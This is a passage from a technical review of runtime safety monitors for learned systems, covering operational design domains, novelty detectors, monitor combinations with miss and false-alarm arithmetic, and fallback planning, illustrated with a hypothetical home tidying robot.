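Christensen and colleagues exclude neural novelty detectors from their method. They argue that a neural detector would have to be trained and assured separately, and would need its own declared domain. Checking that domain with another neural network would require another declared domain, and so on without end. They also object that a neural network can depend on the order of its training data, whereas their method gives the same region for any order.

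The argument about domains is right that a learned detector can't be the final check on where it works. But the chain of checks can be short. A light sensor, for instance, can check that the room is bright enough for the tidying robot's people detector. A maker can therefore use a learned detector if simpler instruments can check the conditions it depends on, although they can't check all of them. For example, the detector may miss a child in an unusual costume even in perfect light.

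A method without neural networks still needs assurance. The kernel method relies on its records and calibration data resembling future use, and Christensen and colleagues have not tested what happens when conditions shift or somebody mislabels a record. The method also needs accurate inputs. An aircraft gets its altitude and vertical speed from conventional instruments, but the tidying robot can count children only with a learned detector. If that detector reports zero when a child is present, the method computes a precise score for conditions the robot isn't in.

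The objection about training order concerns how a network is built. Once the maker has frozen the weights, a network can give the same output for the same input. Reproducible training makes an auditor's work easier, but the resulting boundary can still be in the wrong place.

### Learning the boundary from failures

The kernel method finds where the data are dense, which may not be where the robot is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous conditions stay inside the domain if they appear among the good records. A maker can avoid this by labelling each run by whether the system met a safety requirement.

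Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, did this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that steers an aircraft along a runway. It estimates from a wing-mounted camera how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The team had no information about the network's training images, so it had to find the limits by experiment:

1. It described the conditions to simulate: times from 6 am to 6 pm, six types of cloud, rain in a third of runs, and a starting position up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline.
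2. It ran 500 simulations and checked the requirement at each time step. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there.
3. It kept only quantities that a monitor could measure reliably in service. The weather and time of day qualified, but the camera images did not, because they were what confused the network.
4. It labelled each moment by what happened shortly afterwards, so that the monitor would learn to give a warning. A moment counted as safe if the requirement held in at least eight of ten time steps, starting five steps later.
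5. It trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, and weighted the training to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

The tree raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused the network's errors. Alarms were much rarer under heavy cloud, when there was no shadow. The tree needed no hand-written rule about shadows because the errors depended on time of day and cloud cover, which were already inputs to the tree.

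The aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the centreline. The tree couldn't detect the marks because it had no information about them. When the team added this information, a new tree learned to hand over to manual control after ten time steps on a marked stretch and to switch back afterwards. A person therefore had to notice the missing quantity, as with a missing line in a written list. The skid marks are known in the simulator, but a real aircraft would probably need an up-to-date map or another camera-based detector to identify them.

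A boundary learned this way also applies only to one version of a model. In earlier work, retraining TaxiNet on images from clear afternoons removed the shadow problem, so a monitor learned before retraining would give needless alarms on the retrained model. The maker can rerun the simulations and learn a new tree, which may be quicker than revising a list by hand.

### Searching for the monitor's mistakes

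Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, made the method iterative and applied it to a case study in autonomous driving. The maker learns a monitor, runs the system with it, collects the cases the monitor gets wrong, adds them to the training data and learns a new monitor.

*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) restates the definition behind this work. A history σ of what the monitor can observe is inside the domain only if every possible d-step continuation of every system history that could have produced σ meets the requirement. This resembles Guérin and colleagues' model scope, but it describes safe operation through observable conditions instead of correct outputs. It is also very strict, since one dangerous continuation in a thousand excludes σ. Cluitmans notes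 that a useful monitor may have to tolerate some of these cases.

Cluitmans tested a variant of the loop in a simple simulator, where a car had to avoid a parked car. The monitor used two distances, two closing speeds and the steering angle to predict a crash one second ahead. Each of 50 rounds added 2,000 runs.

| Situation | Result | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| The cars crash if and only if they share a lane, and the monitor is told whether they do | No crashes | One question |
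| The car drives along a road with a parked car ahead | Crashes fell to almost zero after about 20 rounds | Grew from 133 to 213 nodes |
| The car pulls out from behind the parked car | Few crashes, but alarms in nearly every run by the later rounds | Started at 213 nodes and grew |

In the hardest situation, the monitor was arguably better in the early rounds than at the end. The results show that adding mistakes to the training data can make a monitor too sensitive, and that a decision tree can quickly become too large to read. They come from a bachelor's thesis that tried only one kind of learner, so they don't show that the loop generally fails in complex situations.

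The thesis reports how often alarms sounded but not how many were false. Braking changed the random events that followed, so Cluitmans couldn't replay a run to check whether the car would have crashed without braking. *RESCUE* (2026), an evaluation of monitors for VLAs, addresses this problem by saving simulated runs part-way through and continuing them in different ways, for a total of 128,340 continuations.

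Later work has tried to make learned monitors more accurate or train them more efficiently. Cluitmans describes an approach by Torfah's group that trains several trees and either takes a majority vote or chooses the least risky action. *EvoEye* (2026), a monitor for self-driving systems, uses its current weaknesses to guide the search for new simulated scenarios, so that limited simulation time goes to the most informative ones. The paper argues that a monitor with fixed rules can't improve much from extra data, because it can't represent the complicated patterns in that data. A maker may therefore have to accept a less readable monitor to get the full benefit of more simulation.

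### Adding how often conditions occur

A boundary doesn't record how common each condition is. Christensen and colleagues merge repeated records before drawing a boundary, and keep the counts only as supporting evidence. But a maker needs those frequencies to choose representative tests and predict a failure rate.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) adds probabilities to an ontology of operating conditions. The mix of test cases affects measured accuracy, as with the tidying robot's socks and mugs. A classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs scores 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% with the proportions reversed, and 90.7% with Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs.

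The probabilities are difficult to specify because conditions depend on one another. If the light in a living room depends on the season, the time, the weather and the type of window, each with five options, a full table needs 625 rows of probabilities. Wiesbrock instead asks the maker for the overall frequency of each option and a simple function for each dependency, such as how the light dims towards evening. An algorithm then calculates the full set of probabilities as a Bayesian network.

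The maker can use the model to draw test cases in realistic proportions, decide how many tests are enough, reweight old results and find conditions that are too rare in the training data. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic trains. Homes would be harder to model because nobody keeps statistics on details such as how often socks lie in shadow, and a guessed frequency can look as exact as a measured one. The model also gives no probability to conditions missing from the ontology.

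### Asking a vision-language model

Some conditions are easier to state in words than in numbers. A maker could give a camera image to a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, and ask "Is there a child in this room?" or "Is the floor too cluttered to work on?" The maker would not have to set a threshold for clutter or build a separate detector for each condition.

*RoboHarn-Evo* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of matching to help a robot arm carry out long tasks, not to keep people safe. It stores written notes on when a step applies, what it should achieve and when it is complete. A vision-language model selects the notes whose conditions match the current scene. The system then revises the notes according to what happened, so the conditions also come partly from data.

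On six simulated tasks, the notes raised the average success rate from 58% to 83% with GPT-5.5 and from 73% to 92% with GPT-6. These rates also depend on planning and grasping, so they don't show how often the model judged a condition correctly. Without good notes, a typical error is starting on the next block before finishing the current one.

In a separate test of note maintenance, the system started with 24 correct and 12 incorrect notes. Using GPT-6, it repaired or deactivated 11 of the incorrect notes and kept 23 of the correct ones, with another copy of GPT-6 as the judge. Losing one correct note in 24 matters little when a robot is stacking blocks, but in a safety specification the lost line could be "no children", so a person should approve every change.

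A vision-language checker resembles a condition monitor in that each question states a condition an owner or inspector can understand. But a learned model answers the question, and its miss rate can't be inferred from the question's wording. The maker has to measure that rate in trials, as for the people detector, and repeat the trials when the supplier updates the model.

Changing the question also changes the detector, so if a maker keeps rewording "Is there a child?" until the model gets every test image right, the wording is fitted to those images and the score will probably be too high. *RESCUE* guards against the equivalent problem with thresholds by choosing each monitor's threshold on one set of runs, aiming for 5% false alarms, and reporting the actual false-alarm rate on another set.

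Such models can also give different answers to the same question. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) recommends separating the estimate of the situation from the decision about it. For the tidying robot, the vision-language model could output "children: 0, adults: 2", and a fixed rule would decide whether the robot continues. The same estimate would then always lead to the same decision, which makes incidents easier to audit. The model could still produce different estimates from the same image, or the same wrong estimate every time.

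### Where data should not set the boundary

Some limits can't come from performance data, because they don't depend on what the robot can do. The same paper gives the example of a robot that can drive through a crowded hospital corridor but is barred from it at certain hours. Thousands of successful runs would put the corridor inside a data-derived domain, and only the hospital can exclude it. The tidying robot's ban on children is partly a limit of this kind, because its maker may refuse to let it operate near children even if no simulated child has ever been hurt.

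Data-derived boundaries also inherit mistakes that are hard to find by reading. If a simulator draws shadows too faintly, a tree learned from it may contain no rule about clear afternoons, and a reader would have no reason to notice the omission. The kernel region is even harder to read because it can consist of hundreds of thousands of humps. An engineer can compute the score at 120 lux with a fast arm and look up the nearest records, but must first think to check that combination.

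A cautious maker could keep the written list as an outer limit and use the data only to narrow it. The sock failures might then remove dark floors below 200 lux from the domain, but no number of successful runs could add children to it. Christensen and colleagues likewise intend their method to support expert-written domains, not to replace them. A domain narrowed this way also excludes conditions the robot could handle. At the 10% limit, the climb-or-descend region excluded 41% of the known domain, mostly because the recorded flights had never covered that part. A home robot's maker would have to run the robot in more dim rooms, under supervision, before safely widening the boundary.

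## Combining the two at runtime

When a robot has both a condition monitor and a novelty detector, sometimes only one of them raises an alarm. The robot's maker has to decide in advance what it should do in that case.

### Three ways to connect two monitors

In the most cautious arrangement, either alarm stops the robot. The German Aerospace Center's drone used a version of this, relying on its people detector only while both checks passed. In a more permissive arrangement, the robot stops only if both monitors raise an alarm. The monitors can also run in series with different fallbacks, so that a breach found by the condition monitor stops the robot and novelty only slows it down.

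Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of dangerous situations that the two monitors miss, and f₁ and f₂ the shares of safe situations that they wrongly flag. If their errors are independent, both among dangerous situations and among safe ones, the combined rates are:

| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either alarm stops the robot | m₁ × m₂ | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) |
| Both alarms needed | 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) | f₁ × f₂ |

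Suppose the tidying robot's condition monitor misses 30% of dangerous situations and wrongly flags 2% of safe pick-ups, while its novelty detector misses 40% and wrongly flags 5%. At 60 pick-ups a day, nearly all of them safe, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Dangerous situations with no response | Unnecessary stops a day | Unnecessary slowdowns a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition monitor alone | 30% | 1.2 | – |
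| Novelty detector alone | 40% | 3.0 | – |
| Either alarm stops the robot | 12% | 4.1 | – |
| Both alarms needed | 58% | 0.06 | – |
| In series, stop or slow down | 12% | 1.2 | 2.9 |

The series arrangement turns most of the unnecessary stops into slowdowns, but slowing down doesn't always prevent harm. In this example, 18% of dangerous situations trigger only the novelty detector. If slowing down prevents harm in half of those, the robot remains dangerous in 21% of all dangerous situations, compared with 12% when either alarm stops it.

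Requiring both alarms nearly eliminates unnecessary stops, but the pair misses more than either monitor does alone. The pair would never stop for a helium balloon, because a balloon breaches no declared condition. Littlewood and Rushby describe an aircraft with a similar rule in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 failed because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft suppressed its warning unless both main fuel computers had also failed. The designers probably added this rule to avoid false alarms. Investigators recommended that the device's warning should always sound.

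*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* tested the either-alarm arrangement on robot arms, though with two other kinds of monitor. One checks whether the policy's successive plans agree, and the other uses a vision-language model to check whether a video shows progress on the task. In simulated failures where the robot moved smoothly but achieved nothing, the consistency check alone caught 44%, while the pair caught 93% with a 7% increase in false alarms. On a real robot pushing a chair, the consistency check caught eight of ten failures, the vision-language model nine, and the pair all ten. The consistency check is better suited to fast failures, because the vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but far too slow for a swinging arm.

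### When one camera serves both monitors

Multiplying the miss rates gives the wrong answer if one cause can defeat both monitors. The tidying robot's people detector, which is part of its condition monitor, uses the same camera as its novelty detector. Suppose that in 20% of dangerous situations the raised arm blocks the camera's view of the hazard, so both monitors miss it. If their overall miss rates are still 30% and 40%, they must miss 12.5% and 25% of the remaining situations. Together they miss

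20% + 80% × 12.5% × 25% = 22.5%

of dangerous situations, nearly twice the 12% that independence would give. Testing each monitor separately would not reveal this, because the individual rates are the same in both cases. The maker has to test the pair on the same situations.

In general, the joint miss rate is m₁ × m₂ plus a covariance, which is positive when the two monitors tend to miss the same situations. If the condition monitor misses 30% of situations and the novelty detector misses 40%, the joint rate can range from zero, where each catches everything the other misses, to 30%, where the novelty detector adds no protection.

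IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, therefore requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), engineers have to find and remove common causes of failure and failures that spread from one part to the other. They can then treat the learned component as unrelated to safety, but must build the monitor to the integrity level that the component would otherwise have needed. The tidying robot's monitor would probably need its own sensor, such as a pressure-sensitive skin on the arm.

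Engineers cannot assume that a condition monitor is free of faults if it contains a learned people detector. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) studies this problem in vehicles where a simple, verifiable safety layer guards a learned function. When the safety layer also uses learned outputs, the original guarantees still hold if those outputs come from functions independent of the guarded one. A people detector with its own camera and training data might qualify, but one that reuses the policy's vision network would not.

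### A simple monitor that may be perfect

Separate sensors don't make two complicated monitors independent, because some situations, such as a child half hidden behind a sofa, are difficult for both. Littlewood and Rushby show that multiplying probabilities is still valid when one monitor is simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may have no design faults.

Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was flawless. It was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that an engineer might reasonably claim it has no design faults.

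Let p_A be the chance that the complicated system fails on a random demand, and p_B the chance that the simple one has a design fault. Assume pessimistically that a faulty simple system fails whenever the complicated one does. The chance that both fail on a random demand is then at most p_A × p_B. The two probabilities can be multiplied because even a difficult demand, which makes the complicated system more likely to fail, can't introduce a design fault into the simple one.

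Some doubts affect both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby represent these with a probability C, which gives a limit of

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates when no such common fault exists. With C at 1 in 100,000, P_A at 1 in 1,000 and P_B at 1 in 100, the limit is about 2 in 100,000. Half of it comes from C, so even a perfect backup would only halve the limit.

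A sensor shared by a system and its monitor can cause most of the undetected failures. When a monitor supervises a working system, the rate of undetected failures is at most M + F × P, where M is the rate of failures from shared parts, F is the system's own failure rate and P is the chance that the monitor is imperfect. Suppose the tidying robot's policy makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Without shared parts, the limit is one undetected failure in a million hours. If a camera fault also makes both fail once in 100,000 hours, the limit rises to 11 in a million hours, 10 of them from the camera.

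The two-channel result applies only to dangers that both monitors can detect. The light check is a few lines of code, so it could plausibly be perfect. If it has a 1% chance of a design fault, and the novelty detector misses 40% of dark rooms, the pair misses at most 0.4% of them, plus C and any failures of the light sensor. But even a perfect light check can't detect a drifting balloon, so the pair misses balloons as often as the novelty detector alone. If one dangerous situation in ten is a dark room, the rest are like the balloon, and the novelty detector misses 40% of those too, the pair misses about 36% overall. For children, the condition monitor depends on a learned detector, which can't plausibly be perfect.

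A faultless check can also measure the wrong thing. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The monitor followed its rule correctly and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the match between a measured property and the real danger varies from one demand to the next. An engineer therefore has to estimate the reliability of that match and can't include it in a claim of perfection. The tidying robot's light sensor has the same problem when the gripper is working under the sofa.

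### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested a condition monitor, a novelty detector and a failure predictor on their runway detector, separately and in every combination. They trained the runway detector, a network that draws a box around the runway, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

The monitors ran in series. The condition monitor rejected images taken outside a normal approach, defined by the aircraft's position and angles. For example, the aircraft had to be within 3 nautical miles along its track and rolled by no more than 10 degrees. The novelty detector then checked the same four image properties as on the drone, including brightness and edge density. After the network ran, the failure predictor compared its internal features with those from correct detections in training.

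An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, marked something else, or drew a box that matched the runway too loosely. The study used three measures, each a share of all images:

- *Safety gain* is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor rejected the image.
- *Residual hazard* is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor accepted the image.
- *Availability cost* is the share on which the network was right and the monitor rejected the image.

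Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) introduced these measures in a more general form in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. That form compares how safe the whole system would be, and how much of its mission it would complete, with and without the monitor. Its safety gain can be negative if false alarms are themselves dangerous, as on Flight 903. The simpler version treats every error as equally hazardous and every rejection as safe.

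The last column of the table, calculated from the study's results, gives the share of rejected images on which the network was really wrong.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Condition monitor | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Novelty detector | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Failure predictor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
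| Condition and novelty | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Condition and failure | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| Novelty and failure | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

All three monitors together roughly halved the residual hazard, from 20.2% to 10.5%. They also unnecessarily rejected 31.1% of all images, or 39% of the images the network got right.

Much of the improvement came from rejecting so many images. The network was wrong on 20% of all images, so it would also be wrong on about 20% of images rejected at random. Among the images rejected by the condition monitor and the novelty detector, the error rates were barely higher, at 22% and 21%, and with a test set this size the difference could be chance. The failure predictor did clearly better, at 38%. Rejecting as many images at random as the three monitors did would have left a residual hazard of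 about 12%.

The accepted images matter most to a pilot because the aircraft would use them. The network was wrong on 20.2% of accepted images without monitors and still wrong on 17.7% with all three.

Dario and colleagues observe that the combined safety gain nearly equals the sum of the separate gains, and conclude that the monitors complement one another. However, near-additive gains are weak evidence that each monitor finds a different kind of error. The results fit the formulas for independent monitors, which give a residual hazard of 10.0% and an availability cost of 32.2% for all three, close to the measured 10.5% and 31.1%. Monitors that rejected images at random would also be independent, and their gains would add up in much the same way.

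Checking declared conditions may still be useful despite this result. The monitor could check only position and angles, and the network apparently performed almost as well outside those limits as inside them. On the German Aerospace Center's drone, by contrast, performance fell sharply outside the limits. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical use.

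### Noise, fog and blur

In a second experiment, the team degraded the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. It left out the condition monitor, which doesn't use the images. The table gives some of the results, again as shares of all images.

| Change to the images | Network's errors | Errors the novelty detector accepted | Correct results it rejected | Errors the failure predictor accepted |
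|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% |
| Heavy frosted blur | 40.7% | 12.4% | 43.3% | 32.4% |

Under light noise, the novelty detector accepted almost no errors because it rejected 99.8% of images, including nearly all of the roughly two thirds that the network still got right. Dario and colleagues consider this rejection rate acceptable because these faults are rare in practice. They may be more common in homes, where cheap cameras produce noisy images in dim rooms, and the tidying robot could stop every evening.

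Medium frosted blur had the opposite result. The network's error rate nearly doubled, but the novelty detector still rejected about 19% of images, the same share as with clean ones, and let 85% of the errors through. This kind of blur shuffles neighbouring pixels, which probably leaves the four image properties nearly unchanged.

The failure predictor did much worse on degraded images than on clean ones. Under heavy noise, it caught only 6% of the network's errors. The predictor takes its features from that same network, so noise that disrupts the network also disrupts the predictor. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first, then using the failure predictor on the rest. That order helps with noise, but under medium frosted blur the two monitors together still accepted 71% of the errors.

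### Graded fallbacks for the tidying robot

If most novelty alarms are false, stopping the robot for each one would often interrupt its work unnecessarily. But for a declared breach, the maker has already decided that the robot should not work in that condition, and can design and test a stop for it. Hodge and colleagues likewise expect different alerts to lead to different actions. The tidying robot could use the following scheme.

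| Alarm | Immediate response | If the alarm continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared breach, such as a child or dim light | Make a fixed stop designed for that condition | Stay stopped and display the condition | The condition holds again for a set time |
| Novelty | Slow the arm and limit its grip force | Move to a safe position and send the owner a picture | The score falls, or the owner approves that object |
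| Predicted failure | Abandon the attempt and put the object down | Leave the object and report it after a second attempt | The robot moves on to another object |

When several alarms sound at once, the robot should follow the most restrictive response. The owner may approve an unfamiliar chair but shouldn't be able to override the ban on children. A low novelty score must not cancel a declared breach, since a room with a child in it may look familiar.

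Caution has to reduce the harm that the unfamiliar object might cause. Moving slowly gives an adult time to step back but doesn't help a hamster in a closing gripper, so the scheme also limits force. Requests for help can also fail, because an owner who receives several a day may start approving them without looking at the picture.

Road vehicles have similar graded responses. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) lists slowing down, asking the driver to take over, making a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and switching to a less capable algorithm that has a proven safety record. It also gives a limit on the chance of a safety violation, which shows how two monitors can reduce different parts of the risk. In a slightly adjusted form, the limit is

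p_out + (1 − p_out) × p_fail × (1 − d)

where p_out is the chance that the system operates outside its intended scope, p_fail the chance of a dangerous failure inside it, and d the share of those failures that the system detects and handles. The formula pessimistically counts all operation outside the scope as a violation. Suppose the tidying robot works outside its declared domain without detecting it in 0.1% of pick-ups, and would fail dangerously in 1% of the others. If its failure predictor and fallback handle 80% of those failures, the limit is about 0.3%. A better condition monitor would reduce the first term, and a better failure predictor the second.

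A maker could instead merge all the evidence into one confidence estimate, as Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do for their self-parking car. This uses weak signals that would not set off an alarm on their own, such as slightly dim light and a slightly unusual image. But one number doesn't show the owner what to fix, and strong evidence of one kind could outweigh a breach of a declared limit. The maker could avoid this by keeping the declared limits as separate rules and using the estimate only to adjust the robot's speed.

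### A fallback that is safe in the new condition

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models that predict how a robot's surroundings will change, argues that detection shows only that a system can diagnose a problem, not protect against it, unless a response is available in time. The fallback also has to work in the condition that triggered the alarm. For example, a drone that lands whenever its vision fails is safe over a field but not over a busy road.

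Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, have the robot plan its escape before anything goes wrong. MPC, or model predictive control, means repeatedly planning a short way ahead, taking the first step and planning again. Their method works as follows:

1. The engineer defines a *recovery set*, a group of states in which the robot can remain safe without its learned perception. For a drone, this might be standing still on a field.
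2. At every step, the robot makes two plans. The normal plan pursues the task, and the fallback plan ends in the recovery set.
3. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain available if the learned perception fails, such as speed from internal sensors. It also allows for wind and for the usual errors in the drone's estimated position.
4. Both plans must begin with the same movement, so the robot takes a step only if it could still escape afterwards.
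5. If the monitor raises an alarm, the robot follows the last fallback plan it made while its perception was still reliable.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road and could land safely on either side. With this method, it slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had a fallback plan that reached the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision failed crashed onto the road. In another simulation, a drone lost its vision while landing. The method aborted the landing and flew the drone up into open space, while a planner that did not account for vision failures crashed it into the ground.

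The team also tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway, where the fallback was to brake. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position, and its estimates became unreliable in bad weather. The team calibrated a novelty detector on 100 runs, using those in which the network's error exceeded a set limit. Because it uses runs with errors, this calibration limits misses. The chance that the detector fails to raise an alarm by the time of the first excessive error is at most

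δ + 1 / (n + 1) + TV

where δ is a risk level that the maker chooses, n is the number of calibration runs with such an error, and TV measures how far the errors in service differ from those in calibration. TV is zero if the conditions stay the same and the team collects the data with the same controller. To get a useful limit of 5%, the maker needs more than 19 runs with errors.

With the limit set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway in the test runs. In over 80% of the runs where it braked, it would otherwise have left the runway, so most of the stops were necessary. The tests were simulations in which the calibration and test weather had the same distribution. Nobody can calculate TV for a condition that has not yet occurred.

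For the tidying robot, the recovery set might be "object on the floor, gripper open, wheels locked". While carrying a full mug, the robot would move only where it could lower the mug onto floor it had already checked within two seconds, so it would go around an occupied armchair instead of reaching across it. To lower the mug, it could rely on the arm's joint and force sensors, which still work in the dark.

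An unforeseen condition can defeat even this fallback. Locked wheels may slide on a wet floor, or a baby may have crawled onto floor that was clear two seconds earlier. If a balloon's string has caught on the gripper, backing away pulls it tighter. The method's proof assumes that the fallback measurements stay accurate and disturbances stay within known limits, but a novelty alarm may mean that one of these assumptions has failed. The fallback for novelty should therefore depend on as few assumptions as possible, and the maker should test both the fallback and the detector thoroughly in strange conditions.

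The method has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm. That is reasonable for an aircraft that has stopped on a runway, but the tidying robot has about three false novelty alarms a day, so it needs a rule for resuming work. If every declared condition still holds, it could resume after the score has stayed low for a minute or after the owner has approved the object.

### From novelty alarms to new limits

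The same kind of novelty alarm may recur in many homes, and the maker can use those alarms to improve the declared domain or the policy. With the owners' consent, each robot could send the maker a short recording of every novelty alarm. A reviewer would then decide what the maker should change.

| What the reviewer finds | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, and the robot coped | Black ceiling | Add recordings to the training data, then retrain and recalibrate |
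| Harmless, but the robot failed | Folding chair | Collect demonstrations, and keep the robot cautious until it passes new tests |
| Dangerous and measurable | Wet floor | Declare a new condition and add a sensor and a fixed stop |
| Dangerous but hard to measure | Balloon string at arm height | Train a detector for it, or have the owner check before each session |
| A fault in the robot | Smeared lens | Add a self-test and ask the owner to clean the lens |

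After such a review, a wet floor is a foreseen condition, so the maker can state a limit, test the sensor in a few hundred trials and include the result in the safety case.

The maker should be quicker to add restrictions than to remove them. One credible report of a robot sliding on a wet floor is enough to bar robots from wet floors that day. Allowing them back would require a tested policy and a tested fallback, even if many owners had approved the alarms without trouble.

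If 1,000 robots each raise about three false novelty alarms a day, and each alarm takes 30 seconds to review, the maker will spend about 25 hours a day reviewing them. Grouping similar recordings would reduce this, since one decision could cover every recording of a black ceiling. But careless grouping could put a recording of a hamster with recordings of rolled-up socks, so a person should look at several recordings from each group.

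The recordings omit whatever the detector missed, so the maker also needs to review accidents, owners' complaints and a random sample of runs without alarms.

Each correction can cause new problems. Retraining the policy on black ceilings, for example, may make the old novelty threshold unsuitable. A faster policy might carry a mug into positions from which the old fallback can't lower it in time. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends measuring threshold drift and fallback compatibility after every update, and checking that earlier repairs still work. The tidying robot's maker would rerun the tests for every condition it had added after a review, including those the latest update was not supposed to affect.
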